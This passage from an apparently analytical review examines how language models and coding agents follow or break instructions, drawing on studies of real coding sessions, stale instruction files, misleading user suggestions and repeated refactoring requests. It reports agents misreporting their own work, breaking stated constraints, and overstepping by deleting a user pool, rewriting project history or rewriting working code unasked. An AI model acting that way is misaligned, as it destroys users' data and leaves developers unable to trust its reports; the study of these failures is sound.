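Repeated measurements of one model can differ by 20 to 30 per cent, so many of the smaller differences here mean little. That variation is far too small to explain the drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Claude Fable 5, at 317, is only partway back to the level of Opus 4.6. The measurements do not include the GPT-6 models.

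GPT-5.5 could include nearly all of 5,000 different words in a report but lost count of about 100 identical letters, probably because its own text helps it keep track of words more than of repeated letters. It can check whether "revenue" is in its report by looking for the word. A note such as "40 so far" is much less useful in a row of identical letters, because nothing marks which letter was the fortieth. This would also explain why reasoning helped so little. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model produced 224 times as much text with reasoning on. By contrast, when the task was to track named objects as they swapped places, reasoning raised the capacity of 12 out of 13 models.

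Losing count also affected whether models followed a separate instruction. Dai and Fan had told them to return only a single whole number, and 8.6 per cent of replies did not. Most of these replies came from strings beyond the model's capacity. In more than half of them, the model had used up its output budget without giving an answer, so not all of them were formatting errors.

It is unclear how much the test reveals about ordinary work, since a coding agent could count the letters with one line of code. The first version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* took the collapse as evidence that models do not reliably follow rules. The current version is more careful and states that they have not shown counting to be either necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

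Models with a higher counting capacity also tend to manage longer tasks in a separate set of measurements, even after allowing for general ability. The correlation is 0.74, but it covers only 24 models and emerged from a search through 66 benchmarks. It survives a correction for the size of that search, but it remains uncertain whether counting capacity improves predictions of task length. Another experiment tested whether a second task would use up the same capacity. When the experiment was repeated, only one of the second tasks in each of two models still lowered the count by more than the control tasks did. The counting test is therefore better evidence of a particular weakness in keeping a running total than of a general inability to follow rules.

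### Where precision has improved

Models have improved most on constraints they can list and check one by one against the output. They now include hundreds of required words without missing any, and their compliance with simple formatting rules depends less on how the user words them. For these tasks, the number of constraints alone is now a much weaker explanation for why a model breaks one. If a 2026 model breaks one of ten short rules, it probably had the capacity to track all ten.

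The evidence is weaker for rules that require judgement, because the comparison of business assistants includes no model newer than GPT-5. It is weaker still for conditional rules and for prohibitions that must hold throughout a long piece of work. Running AGENTIF on current models would strengthen the evidence on conditional rules, particularly if researchers reported full compliance separately for short and long instructions. Prohibitions in long work need a different test, in which the model takes many actions, any of which could break the rule.

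## What developers objected to in 20,574 coding sessions

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, often taking many actions in response to a single message. Records of real sessions therefore show how well standing rules hold up over long work, and they also contain the developers' complaints. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected such complaints from 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories, the stores in which developers keep a project's code. (This Tang is not the one who played UNO against GPT-4o.)

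### From complaints to episodes

About 14,800 of the sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as text files. Developers had put these files in public repositories, and the researchers gathered all they could find, going back to September 2024. The other 5,785 came from the first release of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of sessions that developers agreed to log publicly between January and April 2026. Developers worked with the agent inside a code editor such as Cursor in about 12,200 of the sessions, and used a command line, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code, in the other 8,300 or so.

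In this study, an episode is a breakdown that the developer objected to in the conversation. The agent had either failed to do what the developer said or misjudged what the developer meant. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. It then described each episode in a few sentences, with supporting quotations.

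This first pass produced 29,896 episodes, many of them doubtful. GPT-5.4 sometimes criticised an agent for something the developer had not minded, or assumed that work missing from the log had not been done. To remove such errors, the researchers had it check every description against its quotations in a second pass, which kept 16,118 episodes, or 54 per cent.

Two human experts then read 200 of the remaining records. All the quotations were genuine, and about 93 per cent of the records described a real episode. Two annotators also read 30 complete sessions to check for missed episodes, and scored each session from 0 (valid episodes were missing) to 2 (none were missing). The average score was 1.77.

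Finally, GPT-5.4 labelled each episode by what went wrong, why it happened, what damage it did and how it ended. Two researchers also labelled 100 of the episodes and settled their disagreements. GPT-5.4's labels matched theirs 82 per cent of the time on average, with 84 per cent agreement on what went wrong, 72 per cent on the cause and only 64 per cent on the severity of any damage. The two researchers had initially agreed on the cause just 65 per cent of the time, so even a careful human reader often can't identify the cause from the conversation.

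### The rules that agents broke

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each problem appeared. The columns add up to more than 100 because an episode could have several problems.

| Problem | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
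| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Constraint violations were the most common problem, appearing in 38.33 per cent of episodes (about 6,200). Agents broke even short instructions that were easy to understand. Some kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Others ignored a request to reuse an existing to-do list, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required. Some continued after repeated objections.

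Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68 per cent of the violations to a failure to follow instructions. They used that label when an instruction was clear and the conversation gave no more specific reason for breaking it, such as ambiguity or forgotten context. The figure therefore suggests that vague wording was not the main problem in most of these cases, but it doesn't explain why the models broke the instructions.

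Only 4.91 per cent of the violations were attributed to a default that overrode the developer's stated preference. For example, a developer asked for minimal code, but the agent added checks for unusual values in data that the project had already validated. Another agent declined to take a screenshot although it had a tool for doing so.

That percentage is probably a poor estimate of how often habits cause violations. A reader can identify a habit only when the agent's choice is recognisably the usual one, and many of the unexplained violations may also come from habit. For example, an agent that keeps asking for confirmation may well be acting from habit, but a reader can't prove that from the conversation.

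In about 1,000 episodes, the agent both broke a constraint and misreported its work, typically by stating that it had met a condition when the conversation showed that it had not. These episodes resemble silent overrides, but in many of them the agent may have failed to check its work, and one usually cannot tell the two apart from a log of the conversation.

### A database column, a user pool and a slide

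In one episode, a developer asked for a minimal change to a database so that a single column would accept empty values. The agent turned this into a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues give the case only a sentence, but a constructed example shows the difference in scale. If the column held customers' telephone numbers, the change could take one line in a common database language:

```sql
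ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN phone DROP NOT NULL;
```

A migration is a script that records such a change so that a team can apply its changes in the same order to every copy of the database. A full workflow might add a numbered file for the change, a second script to reverse it, and instructions for running both. Many professional teams work this way, which may be why the agent did too. But the developer had asked for something small and now had more code to review or remove. Without the word "minimal" in the request, the extra work would have gone beyond what the developer asked for but broken no stated constraint.

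In a second episode, the developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The project kept its accounts in a "user pool" on Amazon's Cognito service and managed the service with Terraform, a tool that changes cloud systems to match a written configuration. Terraform makes some changes by deleting a resource and creating a new one. The agent's edit to the configuration caused Terraform to replace the pool, and the developer angrily reported that this had destroyed users' data.

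The agent's next changes would have deleted the pool again. It then admitted, "I need to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely." The developer had to undo the code and recover the system by hand, and told the agent to plan a safe recovery but not carry it out.

The first deletion may not have broken an explicit instruction, because the study describes the constraint as one the agent should have inferred once the data loss was visible. The second attempt is a clearer violation, because the developer had unmistakably objected by then. The constraint violation category therefore seems to include some rules that developers stated only after the harm.

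In the third case, a developer asked about a presentation, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent went beyond explaining and changed the slides to 4:3, which it called portrait, although 4:3 is also wider than it is tall. The developer replied that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. Tang and colleagues label this as misreading the developer and doing more than the developer asked. The developer had given no instruction about the shape, so this was a departure only in the loose sense, but a literal answer to the question would have avoided the problem.

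Tang and colleagues attribute 44.10 per cent of the episodes in which an agent misread the developer's intent to underspecified instructions. In one episode, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked how to get to the next page.

### What the episodes cost

In 90.50 per cent of episodes, the developer lost effort and trust, but the system was not damaged. Another 8.44 per cent caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a failed build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07 per cent, caused damage that was hard to reverse. These included the user pool episode, one in which an agent finalised a release without confirmation, and one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

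Severity was the least accurate label, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The check on 100 episodes also provides almost no evidence about a category this rare, since a random sample of 100 would usually contain no example of it. The finding that most episodes did no lasting damage is more reliable, but it only covers work that a developer was watching. Among episodes that caused damage, the agent affected something outside the project, such as a live service, in 7.8 per cent of command-line cases and 1.6 per cent of editor cases.

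Only 1,504 episodes show how the problem was resolved. In 91.49 per cent of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 per cent. The outcome of the remaining 14,600 or so episodes is unknown. Many of those problems may have been fixed, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something works.

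The figure for self-correction is low partly because the study records an error only if the developer objects to it. Mistakes that agents notice first therefore rarely appear in the data. The 91.49 per cent shows how much developers had to do about the errors they noticed, but it is weak evidence of how many errors agents catch on their own. Agents corrected themselves in about a fifth of the resolved cases involving faulty commands, which usually produce an immediate error message.

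### A growing share and a falling rate

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Constraint violations made up a growing share of episodes, both in editors and on the command line, while the share with faulty code fell. The share with inaccurate reports grew overall, but the increase was not statistically significant within either setting.

It would be easy to conclude that agents became worse at following instructions. But a share depends on everything else in the total. A constructed example shows how a growing share can accompany a falling count:

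| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Developer messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All episodes | 150 | 60 |
| Constraint violations | 45 | 27 |
| Violations as a share of episodes | 30% | 45% |

The share rises by half, but the number of violations falls by 40 per cent. The share grows because the other episodes fall faster, from 105 to 33. In general,

violations per message = episodes per message × share that are violations

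In the example, the first factor falls to 0.4 times its earlier value and the second rises to 1.5 times. Since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, violations per message fall to 60 per cent of their earlier level.

The study reports a linear decline in the first factor of 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ episodes per message per day, or about 12 fewer episodes per 100 messages over about 450 days. The averages for the whole study were 13.2 episodes per 100 messages in editors and 5.1 on the command line. If the line's average lay between those two figures, it began at no more than about 19 episodes per 100 messages and ended at no more than about 7.

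For violations per message to have stayed level, their share would then have had to grow to more than two and a half times its starting value, for instance from 20 per cent to over 50. That is possible but would be a very large change, given an average share of 38 per cent, so violations per message probably fell. This is a rough inference from a fitted line. Tang and colleagues do not report the rate of violations over time, but they have released their labels and details of each session, so other researchers could calculate it directly.

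The rate could have fallen even if the agents did not improve, because command-line sessions had fewer episodes per message and became more common late in the period. A complete move from editors to the command line would lower the average from 13.2 to 5.1 even if agents in both settings stayed the same. The researchers checked the trends in shares separately for each setting but did not do this for the overall rate, so the change of setting could account for much of the decline.

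The two settings also provide a real example of a higher share occurring with a lower rate. Violations made up 49.5 per cent of command-line episodes and 32.3 per cent of editor episodes, but multiplying by the episode rates gives about 2.5 violations per 100 messages on the command line and 4.3 in editors. Command-line users therefore complained of broken constraints less often per message, even though these accounted for more of their complaints.

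Constraint violations and faulty code also appeared in the same session 0.71 times as often as they would if they were unrelated. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that following constraints and writing correct code are distinct aspects of an agent's behaviour. That is plausible, but violations were more common on the command line and faulty code was more common in editors, so combining the two settings could produce some of the pattern.

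### Sessions that succeed after corrections

Baumann and colleagues describe more broadly how these sessions go. Their dataset has grown since its release in April 2026, and its main figures have changed with it.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | about 6,000 | almost 18,000 |
| Agent-written code that survived into commits | 44% | 59% |
| Messages that objected to or interrupted the agent | 44% | 50% |

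A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves to the project's history. The April figures come from the abstract of the first version of *SWE-chat*, and the later figure for objections covers only Claude Code.

Most sessions went fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the success of each one from 0 to 100, and 87.5 per cent received at least 50. Human raters who scored a sample gave similar ratings. The true success rate is probably lower, because a developer who abandons an agent's work entirely may never commit the log. If developers had abandoned a fifth of all sessions and each counted as zero, the average rating would fall from 73 to 59.

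The success rate can be high even when users object frequently, because they often correct an agent until the result is acceptable. In one session, a user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, so it was mostly up to users to keep it on task.

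Baumann and colleagues count half of all messages as objections, but these include messages in which users changed their minds or supplied information they had left out, so the agent did not necessarily break an instruction half the time. The small model that sorted the messages agreed with human judgement on whether a message was an objection in 79 per cent of a test sample. Tang and colleagues require evidence of a specific breakdown and can combine several messages into one episode, which helps explain why their command-line rate is about a tenth as high.

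Discarded code is an even looser measure of departures. Before committing, users deleted about 30 per cent of the code that agents wrote, and the agent or the user rewrote most of the other code that did not survive. Some of the discarded code may have broken an instruction, but a developer might also delete a correct experiment or code for a feature that is no longer needed.

The share of code that survived rose from 44 to 59 per cent between the two releases, which may partly reflect progress. But the number of repositories also more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85 to 69 per cent, so the two figures describe different groups of users and agents. Rates of objection and interruption stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while several new models appeared.

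### Harder work and unrecorded models

A stable rate of complaints could hide improvement if users give better agents harder work, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimates what each task would have cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimated value rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. Anthropic describes the estimates as coarse, and a task can be worth more without being harder.

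Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for the most experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. Changes in the number of complaints can therefore result from changes in users' behaviour as well as in the agents'.

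Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their most difficult tasks doubled. This is better evidence of progress than a fall in complaints alone, because easier tasks would not explain it. But Anthropic was studying its own product and employees, and many interventions don't involve a broken instruction.

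Counting only the problems that developers objected to also affects the mix of problems recorded. Tang and colleagues note that developers tend to complain about a broken rule but may fix a small coding error in the editor without mentioning it. The figure of 38.33 per cent may therefore overstate how common violations are relative to faulty code, but it also leaves out every violation that the developer never noticed. Some complaints may concern an agent that did as it was told, for instance by following an outdated instruction file.

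The study cannot show which models broke the most constraints. SpecStory's files do not record the model, and more than 9,000 sessions in the study lack even the name of the agent. In the SWE-chat sessions, Claude models produced 94.9 per cent of the responses whose model was recorded, which leaves too few responses from other models for a useful comparison.

A comparison is fairer when different models do the same work. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat. Each agent started with the same project and opening request. A language model then played the user, raising the original user's later requests and objections only when the agent's work called for them. Stronger agents generally completed more of the work and needed fewer corrections.

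Because the tasks stay the same, a shift to harder work cannot obscure an improvement. However, the tasks are unusually tidy, because Wu and colleagues kept fewer than 1 per cent of their initial sessions and chose those with clear goals and checkable outcomes. They also count corrections for broken instructions together with corrections made for any other reason. The count supports the view that better models need less correction overall, but it cannot show whether constraint violations are falling as fast as coding errors.

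## Agents that obey a mistaken instruction

Developers in the recorded coding sessions complained most often about agents that broke a stated constraint, but an agent can also cause trouble by following one. If an instruction is out of date or based on a wrong diagnosis, following it exactly may produce work the user does not want. A test of instruction following would still score that work as fully compliant.

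### A file that no longer describes the code

Teams use instruction files to record how a project does things, but they often don't update the files when the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which nearly three quarters of such files had never changed after their first commit. A team might, for example, switch from `print`, Python's basic command for showing text, to `logging`, which records messages with their time and severity. If nobody edits the file, every agent still gets the instruction to use `print`.

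Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with conflicts of this kind. In each one, the instruction file called for certain conventions, the working code consistently used others, and a feature request mentioned neither. To add the feature, a model had to choose between the two four or five times. The choices were of 16 kinds, such as how to store amounts of money. Each kind appeared in both directions. For example, the instruction file called for `logging` in some projects and the code used it in others, so a model's general preference for `logging` could not favour either outcome.

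Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each worked through every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. In half of the runs, the user's instruction file contained one extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
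|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1 per cent of the two agents' choices followed the file and 4.2 per cent followed the code. With it, 91.4 per cent followed the code. Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict and followed the file anyway. In one reply it listed the modules that still used `logging` and said they went against the file. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, typically removing about 200 lines across nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

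Claude Code's behaviour is easier to defend than these figures make it look. It obeyed a clear written instruction, left the existing code alone and told the user about the conflict, which is much easier to excuse than rewriting nine files for a small feature request. It also had little way of knowing that the file was the outdated source. A team that had just decided to move from `logging` to `print` could have the same file and code, and would want new code to follow the file. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date. Their sentence redirects agents very effectively, but it does not help them tell an old rule from a new one. Halfway through such a change, it would make them copy the convention that the team was abandoning.

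Agents seem to follow such files even when the rule is plainly bad. In an earlier experiment, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), agents followed the written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials. When the researchers reversed the conflict so that the standard required the worse practice, the agents still obeyed, for instance by handling money in a number format that introduces rounding errors. In Xu and Wu's projects, however, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money. It may have been more careful about a convention that could produce wrong sums.

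### Why the file outranks the code

Xu and Wu attribute the results to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. The agent software puts the instruction file in a user message, so the model receives it as an instruction. The model receives the code as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to give system prompts and user messages priority over tool output, because a web page or document may contain hidden text meant to redirect the agent. This protection is valuable, but it also gives an old statement about the code priority over the code itself.

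The wording of the file makes this worse. "Use print for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but it describes how the code looked when somebody wrote it. Once the code changes, the command stays in the file even though it no longer describes the code accurately.

This would explain why noticing the conflict made so little difference to Claude Code, and why one sentence was enough to reverse the outcome. That sentence is also an instruction, so the model can obey by following the code. Claude Code introduces the file with an emphatic statement that the model must follow it exactly, but this cannot be the main reason the model followed the file, because Codex CLI adds no such statement and followed the file more often.

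The experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that agents rank all their sources equally but prefer a stated rule to an example. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by delivering the same line as tool output and checking whether agents still follow it.

### A plausible suggestion that is wrong

Users can also mislead an agent without ordering it to do anything, by describing a problem and adding a wrong theory of its cause. Programmers call a version of this the XY problem, in which someone asks about an attempted solution, X, instead of the real problem, Y. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives the example of a driver who asks how to fit a louder stereo when the engine is making a terrifying rattle.

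The researchers took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a wrong suggestion to each. For most of them, a language model that could see the correct solution wrote the suggestion, phrased as a confident opinion beginning "I think". For the customer-service tasks, human experts designed the suggestions. The rest of the task and the method of scoring stayed the same, so an agent could still succeed by ignoring the advice. If *S* is a model's score on the original tasks and *S*ₓᵧ its score on the altered ones, the relative change is

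Δ = ( *S*ₓᵧ − *S* ) / *S*

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved 60 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that an agent does by typing commands. With the suggestions it solved 32, so Δ is (32 − 60) / 60, or −46.7 per cent, the largest drop in the study. The table gives Δ in per cent for all five models.

| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
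|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −22.7 | −11.2 | −26.5 | −37.2 | −25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | −20.5 | −16.1 | −10.5 | −9.2 | −10.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer software tasks) | −16.5 | −16.2 | +2.4 | −20.3 | −30.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (typed commands) | −24.2 | −9.1 | −20.0 | −34.4 | −46.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −15.9 | −8.7 | −6.3 | −11.6 | −11.2 |
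| MCP-Atlas (research with tools) | −20.6 | −6.0 | −17.8 | −18.0 | −26.2 |

The only gain was three extra tasks out of 200. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost about eight of the tasks it had originally solved and gained about eleven others, so the improvement could easily be chance.

Wu and colleagues also calculated the change using only the tasks that each model had solved without the suggestion. On that measure, all 30 results are losses, ranging from 6.5 to 50.0 per cent. They regard this as the purest measure of the effect of bad advice, but it probably overstates the effect, because a model can fail a task on a second attempt even without advice.

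### A username with an invisible ending

One of the altered tasks comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites in Python. In the original bug report, Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, points out that Django's check on usernames accepts a name that ends in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. The check compares the name with a pattern ending in `$`. In Python, that symbol matches the end of the text but also matches just before a final newline. The symbol `\Z` matches only the very end, so swapping one for the other fixes the fault:

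```python
re.search(r'^[\w.@+-]+$',  'alice\n')   # matches, so the name is accepted
re.search(r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z', 'alice\n')   # no match, so the name is rejected
```

According to the added suggestion, the validators (the parts of the program that check names) "are working as designed", and the login forms should be changed to strip newlines from whatever the user types. This plausible change would hide the problem from anyone who signs up through a form. But a program that creates accounts without the form would still rely on the faulty check, and a test that passes `'alice\n'` directly to the validator would still fail.

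An agent can discover this by running one line of code. Gemini 3.5 Flash evidently took the suggestion seriously, because its reasoning on this task describes cleaning the form's input as its own initial idea. Wu and colleagues found several cases in which an agent adopted the user's theory and presented it as its own first idea.

The ability to run tests limits the damage. On SWE-bench Verified, the source of this task, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 78.0 per cent of the original tasks and 70.8 per cent with the misleading suggestions added. When the system prompt also included an order to follow the user's suggestions exactly, it still solved 60.6 per cent.

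### Warnings and unspoken objections

A general warning in the system prompt, telling the agent that users may propose steps that don't address their real problem, helped in some settings but not others. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop shrank from 46.7 to 18.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench and from 25.9 to 15.0 per cent in customer service, but stayed at about 11 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

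A second warning quoted the wrong suggestion and told the agent to ignore it. This removed nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses, which confirms that the suggestions caused them. But it isn't a practical remedy, because whoever writes the warning must already know which suggestion is wrong.

In customer service, much of the problem was that agents did not voice their objections. The Gemini models recognised the flaw or the relevant company policy in their written reasoning in about 92 per cent of conversations, but in roughly a quarter to a third of those they did not tell the customer. The warnings made them much more likely to do so.

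In most of the cases of compliance that Wu and colleagues identified (54 to 89 per cent, depending on the model), the agent accepted the suggestion as fact. Agents therefore need to check suggestions that they do not doubt, as well as voice the doubts they have.

### Whether capability solves the problem

Wu and colleagues suggest that greater capability alone may not remove these drops, because models seemed more susceptible on benchmarks where they had originally scored well. This is a weak reason, since high scores on a benchmark can mean that the benchmark is easy rather than that the models are capable. The pattern is also inconsistent. The models' original scores on SWE-bench Verified were the second highest of the six benchmarks, yet the average drop there was the second smallest.

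Comparing the models gives mild evidence the other way. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest original score and the smallest drop, at 11 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest original scores and the largest drops, at 25 and 22 per cent. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because it had the second-highest original score but dropped 20 per cent. Five models are too few to settle whether capability matters, but their results don't suggest that it is irrelevant.

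Other studies support the remark better. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models' resistance to misleading suggestions was only weakly related to how well they reasoned without them. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models a faulty program and a confident but wrong diagnosis. The models mostly recognised that the diagnosis was wrong when asked about it separately, but when asked to use it to repair the program, they followed it and did worse than with a correct diagnosis.

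Jaiswal and colleagues also report that more reasoning did not help, but several models used up their output budget on reasoning before they wrote any code, so this was hardly a fair test.

The newest models are much better at resisting a user's mistaken claim in at least one setting. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gives a model a student's correct solution to an engineering problem, along with the student's claim that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the solution was correct in 96.5 per cent of cases, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 92.5 per cent. On problems that each model could solve itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the correct solution 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

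That is a large improvement within one company's models. But a new generation is trained differently as well as being more capable, so the improvement may not come from ability alone. Judging a finished solution is also simpler than resisting bad advice during a long task. *XYEval* includes no models from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generations.

### Ten requests to refactor the same code

Repeating a request can also push an agent to keep obeying after obedience stops being useful. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Wish Is My Commit* with refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They chose 50 short, clean implementations of standard algorithms and ten highly graded student programs, all in Java. A second language model played a novice who asked for more refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to change or why. Testing five models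 this way produced 3,000 turns.

Nearly all the improvement on the usual measures of code quality came in the first turn, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns. On the algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped editing at about the third turn on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about the fifth, while the three GPT models mostly kept editing until near the end.

When agents did stop editing, they often said why. One replied, "I won't make changes just because the request is repeated." But they frequently resumed editing at the next request. After its first stop on the algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 went on to change lines amounting to 6.7 times the original code, compared with 1.4 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 times for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 has no figure because it never stopped.

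These totals make early stopping look worse than it is. Opus had about seven turns left in which it could start changing the code again, whereas a model that first stops at the tenth turn has none. But this doesn't explain the gap between the two Claude models. For each remaining turn, Opus changed roughly as much code as the original contained, and Sonnet changed less than a third of that amount.

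Jiang and colleagues also report that agents edited the code in the same turn in which they said that no change was needed. For Opus on the student programs, this happened in 71.7 per cent of the turns that contained such a statement. This finding is much less secure than the evidence of resumed editing, which relies only on comparing versions of the code. It depends on a keyword search that the researchers had tuned to find turns without edits, and 28 per cent of all the turns it flagged contained an edit. The researchers count these turns as errors when they evaluate the search and as contradictions when they evaluate the agents. Some are probably harmless remarks, such as that the rest of the code is already in good shape.

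How far the agents were at fault is debatable. The user asked for refactoring every time, so an agent that refused departed from an explicit instruction. Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated user as semi-adversarial. But refactoring is meant to improve code, and the agents had sometimes just explained that nothing was left to improve. Asking the user for a concrete goal was probably the most helpful response, and the agents did so in 275 of the 454 turns without edits.

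### What stricter obedience costs

Training a model to follow instructions more strictly should make it break fewer constraints. But it also removes the lapses that used to protect users when they worded an instruction badly.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes this effect in code review. It states that the model interprets prompts more literally than its predecessors, so if told to report only serious problems, it may find as many bugs as before but leave out the minor ones. Suppose a program contains 10 serious bugs and 30 minor ones, and both an old and a new model find all 40. The old model ignores the limit and reports everything, while the new one reports 10. The new model has followed the instruction, but its score on a test that measures the share of bugs reported is 25 per cent, compared with the old model's 100 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether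 the user meant the limit or added it only to restrain the old model's nitpicking.

OpenAI similarly describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts literally and thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, if a user asks Claude whether it can suggest some changes, it will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted them made. The developer whose slides an agent reshaped without being asked might welcome this literal reading, but other users will find it obtuse.

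Making an agent more or less obedient cannot stop it from both following mistaken instructions and refusing sound ones. Suppose an agent receives 100 instructions, of which 95 are sound and 5 are mistaken, and it becomes suspicious of 4 of the mistaken ones and 10 of the sound ones. If it obeys every instruction, it follows all 5 mistaken ones. If it refuses every instruction it is suspicious of, it still follows 1 mistaken instruction and also refuses 10 sound ones.

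| What the agent does when suspicious | Mistaken instructions followed | Sound instructions overridden | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys anyway | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows its own judgement | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Asks | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Most instructions are sound, so even a fairly perceptive agent does more harm than good if it acts on every suspicion, and it may replace a valid instruction with its own choice. Asking first avoids this, but 10 of the 14 questions are unnecessary, and nobody may be there to answer them. OpenAI acknowledges this drawback in its guidance for GPT-6 Astra, which is more likely to ask questions and so may stop when the user expects it to continue. Obeying and reporting the doubt, as Claude Code did with the outdated files, is a sensible compromise when the choice is easy to reverse, but not when the instruction would delete customers' data.

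The solution is for agents to get better at telling mistaken instructions from sound ones. This may be harder with instructions than in ordinary conversation. *Pander Score* (2026) found that all 18 models it tested accepted assumptions inside an instruction that they would have disputed in conversation. Accepting them is often right, for example when a user is preparing one side of a debate, but the model can still mention that an assumption may be false.

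Evidence from factual questions suggests that it is difficult to train models to defer only when they should. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models switched to an answer that someone else endorsed, which was correct in half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's answer far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21 per cent of the time against 78 per cent), but it also switched far less often when a source described as reliable endorsed the answer (27 per cent against 98 per cent). Prompts that made models less deferential to users also made them less likely to accept good evidence.

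Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, produced the same trade-off by training small open models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on fact-checking questions to keep a correct answer when a user pushed back without evidence. Unjustified changes fell by 33 percentage points, but justified corrections, in which the model fixed a wrong answer after seeing supporting evidence, fell by about 50. On mathematical problems, training the same model to accept evidence raised justified corrections by 15 points and unjustified changes by 12.

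Training on both aims at once worked better, improving both behaviours on three of the four sets of questions for that model. For Qwen3 8B, which resisted pressure well before training, it improved both on only one of the four. These are small models answering factual questions, so the effect may not be the same size in leading models that follow instructions. The results still suggest that developers need to train models on mistaken and sound instructions together, and to measure how a model handles each.

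## Business documents changed without notice

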